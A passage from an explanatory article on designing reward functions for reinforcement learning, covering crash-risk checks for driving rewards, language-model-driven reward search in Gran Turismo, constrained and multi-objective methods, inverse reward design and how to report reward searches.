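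The risk check turns a reward into a statement about crashes. Let G be the return of a trajectory. The reward is indifferent between staying parked and driving when a share p of trips succeeds, where

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose that parking earns 0, a successful 10-kilometre trip earns 10 and a crash halfway earns −90. Then p is 0.9, which means nine successful trips per crash, or 95 kilometres. Any car that crashes less often than that earns more by driving than by staying at home. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. The most cautious one would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they do. (One of the nine was written for a racing game, which nobody should hold to road standards.)

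A designer can also use the same equation to set a weight without training an agent. To require a million kilometres per crash in this example, the designer must set the return of the crash trajectory to about −1,000,000. A sweep over penalties of 1, 10 and 100 would fall far short of that. But a penalty that large would teach an agent that still crashes constantly to stay parked, so the paper suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. A designer who picks the penalty by how well agents train will tend to keep the small one.

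Other faults are in the reward terms themselves rather than their weights. A common progress term rewards the share of the route covered. A taxi that always drops its passenger halfway then scores as well on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, and changing the weight on progress cannot make either score higher than the other. The paper suggests expressing outcomes in money, which removes the need for weights between different units. It cites the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value for a statistical life, 11.6 million dollars. The difficulty is then setting a price on outcomes like a frightened passenger.

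Later reviews describe much the same practice. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds no intuitive guidelines for balancing the aims of driving. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) concludes that optimising the weights alone often helps little, because agents may still favour whichever term has the largest values. It describes an alternative, CaRL, which mainly rewards completing the route. In CaRL, an infraction either ends the episode or multiplies the reward by a penalty factor.

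### Language models as reward designers

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in reward design. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tested this on a racing game for which Sony AI had already trained a superhuman agent, GT Sophy, using a reward that experts had refined over a long time. They gave a deliberately vague instruction to win races, obey standard motorsport rules and show good sportsmanship.

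In each of four rounds, a language model (GPT-4o) writes ten rewards, each a weighted sum of terms, and sets the weights. A filter uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to keep the five that agree best with earlier judgements. The system trains an agent on each, and a model that can process video (GPT-4.1) compares the agents in pairs. A person comments on the winner, and the comments go into the next round. After the last round, the system does a full training run with the winner's reward.

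A full run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each run in the search is a fifth as long, so 20 of them take about 40 days of machine time. Testing every combination of five values for each of five weights would take 17 years, even with these shorter runs.

Ma and colleagues repeated the whole search ten times and trained three agents on each final reward. They counted an agent as acceptable if it spent no more time in collisions or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

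| Outcome | Ten rewards per round, human comments | One reward per round, human comments | Ten rewards per round, no human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 10/10 | 8/10 | 3/10 |
| Better average place than GT Sophy | 3/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

The human comments clearly mattered, because a split as uneven as 10 against 3 would occur only about 0.3 per cent of the time if they made no difference. The evidence that writing more rewards per round helps to beat GT Sophy is weak, because chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 3 against 1 in 58 per cent of cases. The scores also cover only the middle half of each agent's 100 test races, so they leave out the worst ones.

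The video model's judgments matched those of human judges 74 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with one another (79 per cent). The filter probably contributed little, because it predicted which agents would do better only after about 100 comparisons, and each search collected ten per round.

### Wrong weights or wrong terms

All 200 rewards that Ma and colleagues analysed had terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, and 91 per cent had one for smooth driving. To test whether the rewards differed in more than their weights, the researchers adjusted each one's weights to match the best generated reward as closely as possible on recorded races. The average correlation with the best reward was then nearly 1. The language model had written almost the same terms each time, so much of the difference between good and bad rewards seemed to come from their weights.

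They tested this on two searches that had ended badly. For each, they adjusted the weights of the final reward in the same way and trained three new agents on it. The adjustment fixed one of the rewards. With the other, the agents placed higher but collided more, even though the adjusted reward was almost perfectly correlated with the good one.

In the first case, the terms were adequate and the weights were wrong. The second looks like a fault in the terms, but the matching procedure could also have produced it. Rare events have little effect on a correlation. Suppose that the reward for progress has a standard deviation of 1 per step, and that a collision subtracts 5 but happens on only one step in 1,000, regardless of progress. A reward with no collision penalty would still have a correlation of 0.99 with this one. The matching may therefore have left the collision weight far too low.

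A sweep over the collision weight would help show whether the reward terms were good enough. If some weight produced agents that place well and rarely collide, they were. If none did, the next step would be cross-evaluation, which means scoring the agent trained on the good reward under the adjusted reward. If it earned more than the agents trained on the adjusted reward, that would point to a learning failure. If it earned less, the terms would be the most likely problem. An ordinary designer can't use Ma and colleagues' method instead of the sweep, because the method needs a good reward to copy.

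### What the repeats repeat

Some newer systems give the language model less freedom or less information. *SUN* (2026), a system for robots, lets a language model choose reward weights but not add, remove or redefine terms, so it can't repair a wrong term. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) doesn't tell its language model the task. The model is given only what the agent can observe and do, and writes ten rewards. A video model then judges the trained agents in a tournament. The tasks are three kinds of grid puzzle and finding a hidden button with a robot arm.

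Triantafyllidis and colleagues trained each reward with ten seeds on the grid puzzles and five on the robot task. They showed the video model only the median seed for each reward, which avoids picking a lucky run but can hide frequent failures. In 11 cases, the model classified the task as solved. In a later audit, 94 of the 105 training runs behind these classifications completed the task in at least half of their last 1,000 episodes, though for one reward only six of ten seeds did.

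These seeds repeat the training but not the writing of the rewards, so unlike Ma and colleagues' ten searches, they don't show how often a new search would succeed. *Hyperagents* (2026), which has language-model agents write rewards for a simulated four-legged robot, generates a new reward for every repeat. It evaluates each agent three times, and three more times if at least one of the first three scores is above zero. This saves computing time, but an agent that succeeds one time in five will fail all of the first three evaluations about half the time and won't be evaluated again.

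### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A designer may find it easier to say how much damage is acceptable than to price it. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer sets a limit and the algorithm adjusts the weight, called a *multiplier*, during training. For the vacuum cleaner with a limit of four knocks, the multiplier λ follows

λ ← max(0, λ + η(D − 4))

where D is the current average number of knocks and η is a step size. With η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the fast policy with its 8 knocks raises λ by 0.4 each time. Once λ passes 0.6, the careful policy with 3 knocks becomes optimal, and λ falls by 0.1 each time until the fast policy returns.

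This replaces a grid over w with a single, often longer, training run. But λ never settles in this example. The robot drives fast on one outing in five, and those outings fail the owner's test even though the average over all outings is exactly 4 knocks and 7.6 zones. The epidemic example had the same problem with averages. The method also needs a suitable η, and it can't limit a harm that nobody measures.

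A sweep over the limit is still useful, because it shows how much progress increases with each extra knock allowed. A small sweep of fixed penalties around the average multiplier would also reveal the two policies that the algorithm alternates between.

### Choosing after training

With multi-objective methods, designers train a set of policies and choose the weights afterwards. For the vacuum cleaner, the set contains the fast, careful and parked policies with their totals, and the owner picks one. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* recommends this for terms whose importance changes, such as fuel cost. When the price of petrol rises, the operator reweights the fuel term and picks again without retraining.

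This approach requires training and storing more policies, or one network that takes the weights as an input, and the number of useful policies can grow quickly with the number of reward terms. Methods that assume a weighted sum also never return the gentle policy, because it isn't optimal at any weight. Somebody still has to choose a policy, and the checks on trajectories and risk apply to that choice too.

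A sweep that records each term separately is a simple version of such a method. It can also test whether a more elaborate version's set of policies is complete. If an agent trained from scratch at some setting earns more than every policy in the set, the set is missing a better policy for that setting.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design* starts from the assumption that the written reward is only a clue to what the designer wants. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, build on this idea. Their designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method infers one common reward from all of them. It assumes that a designer whose true reward is θ writes the reward r in environment M with probability

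P(r | θ, M) ∝ exp(β · R(ξ_r; θ))

where ξ_r is the best trajectory under r in M, R is its value under the true reward, and β measures how reliable the designer is. In other words, designers tend to write rewards that lead to behaviour they like.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's designer can write a penalty of 0.3, 1 or 3, which lead to the fast, careful and parked policies, and that β = 1. The designer writes 1. The probability of this choice would be 18 per cent if the true penalty were 0.3, 79 per cent if it were 1, and 2 per cent if it were 3. If all three penalties were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities are now about 18, 80 and 2 per cent. In an empty flat, every penalty leads to the same driving, so the three would stay equally likely, and a robot moving from there to a furnished flat would have reason to be careful. With several flats, the method multiplies the probabilities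 from each.

In two user studies, participants needed 51 per cent less time on average to design a separate reward for each environment than to design one reward for all of them. The rewards inferred from the separate designs lost 70 per cent less value in new environments than the jointly designed ones. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. In the first study, with 30 online participants, the researchers showed people the intended trajectory, which is easier than starting from a vague goal.

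The calculation takes a lot of computation, because the probabilities have to add up to 1 over all the rewards the designer might have written, and each of these requires solving a planning problem. Ratner and colleagues therefore use a random sample of rewards. The formula also treats designers' mistakes as random, whereas most participants in Booth and colleagues' study made the same one. The method would assign a high probability to the wrong intended reward if it were given the reward written by the participant whose agent drank for ever.

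A reward sweep across the training environments shows the behaviour that each possible reward produces, which the calculation requires. It also shows in which environments different weights lead to different behaviour. If the behaviour is the same at every penalty, as in the empty flat, the designer needs another environment.

### What to report about a reward search

Readers can judge a result from any of these methods only if they know how the designer arrived at the reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of agents that write and repair code, calls for explicit reporting of reward design. Papers should report at least the four items that only one of ten driving papers gave in full. If the reward includes shaping, the paper should state the true reward separately and report the return under both rewards.

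A paper should also describe the search, including every reward tried. It should report the number of rewards, the ranges of the weights, the seeds and training length for each reward, and the rule for choosing the final one. Readers can't estimate the selection bias without knowing how many rewards were tried. Results for the final reward should come from seeds that weren't used in the search.

*MedCaseAgent* (2026), which describes a system that writes reports on rare diseases, does part of this in one short table. The table compares four sets of reward weights, each used to train the same starting model, with average scores from 70.65 to 71.68. A fifth row sets the weight on finding the right source papers to zero, and the average falls to 69.83. This row lets readers compare the effect of removing a term with the effect of reweighting it, although differences this small need repeated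 training runs to confirm.

If researchers tune the reward while using their own algorithm, comparisons with other algorithms will favour theirs. Booth and colleagues point out that the same applies to tests that remove one component of an algorithm, since performance may drop only because the reward was tuned with that component in place. Researchers should give each algorithm or variant its own reward search with the same budget, and evaluate them all on the same task metric.
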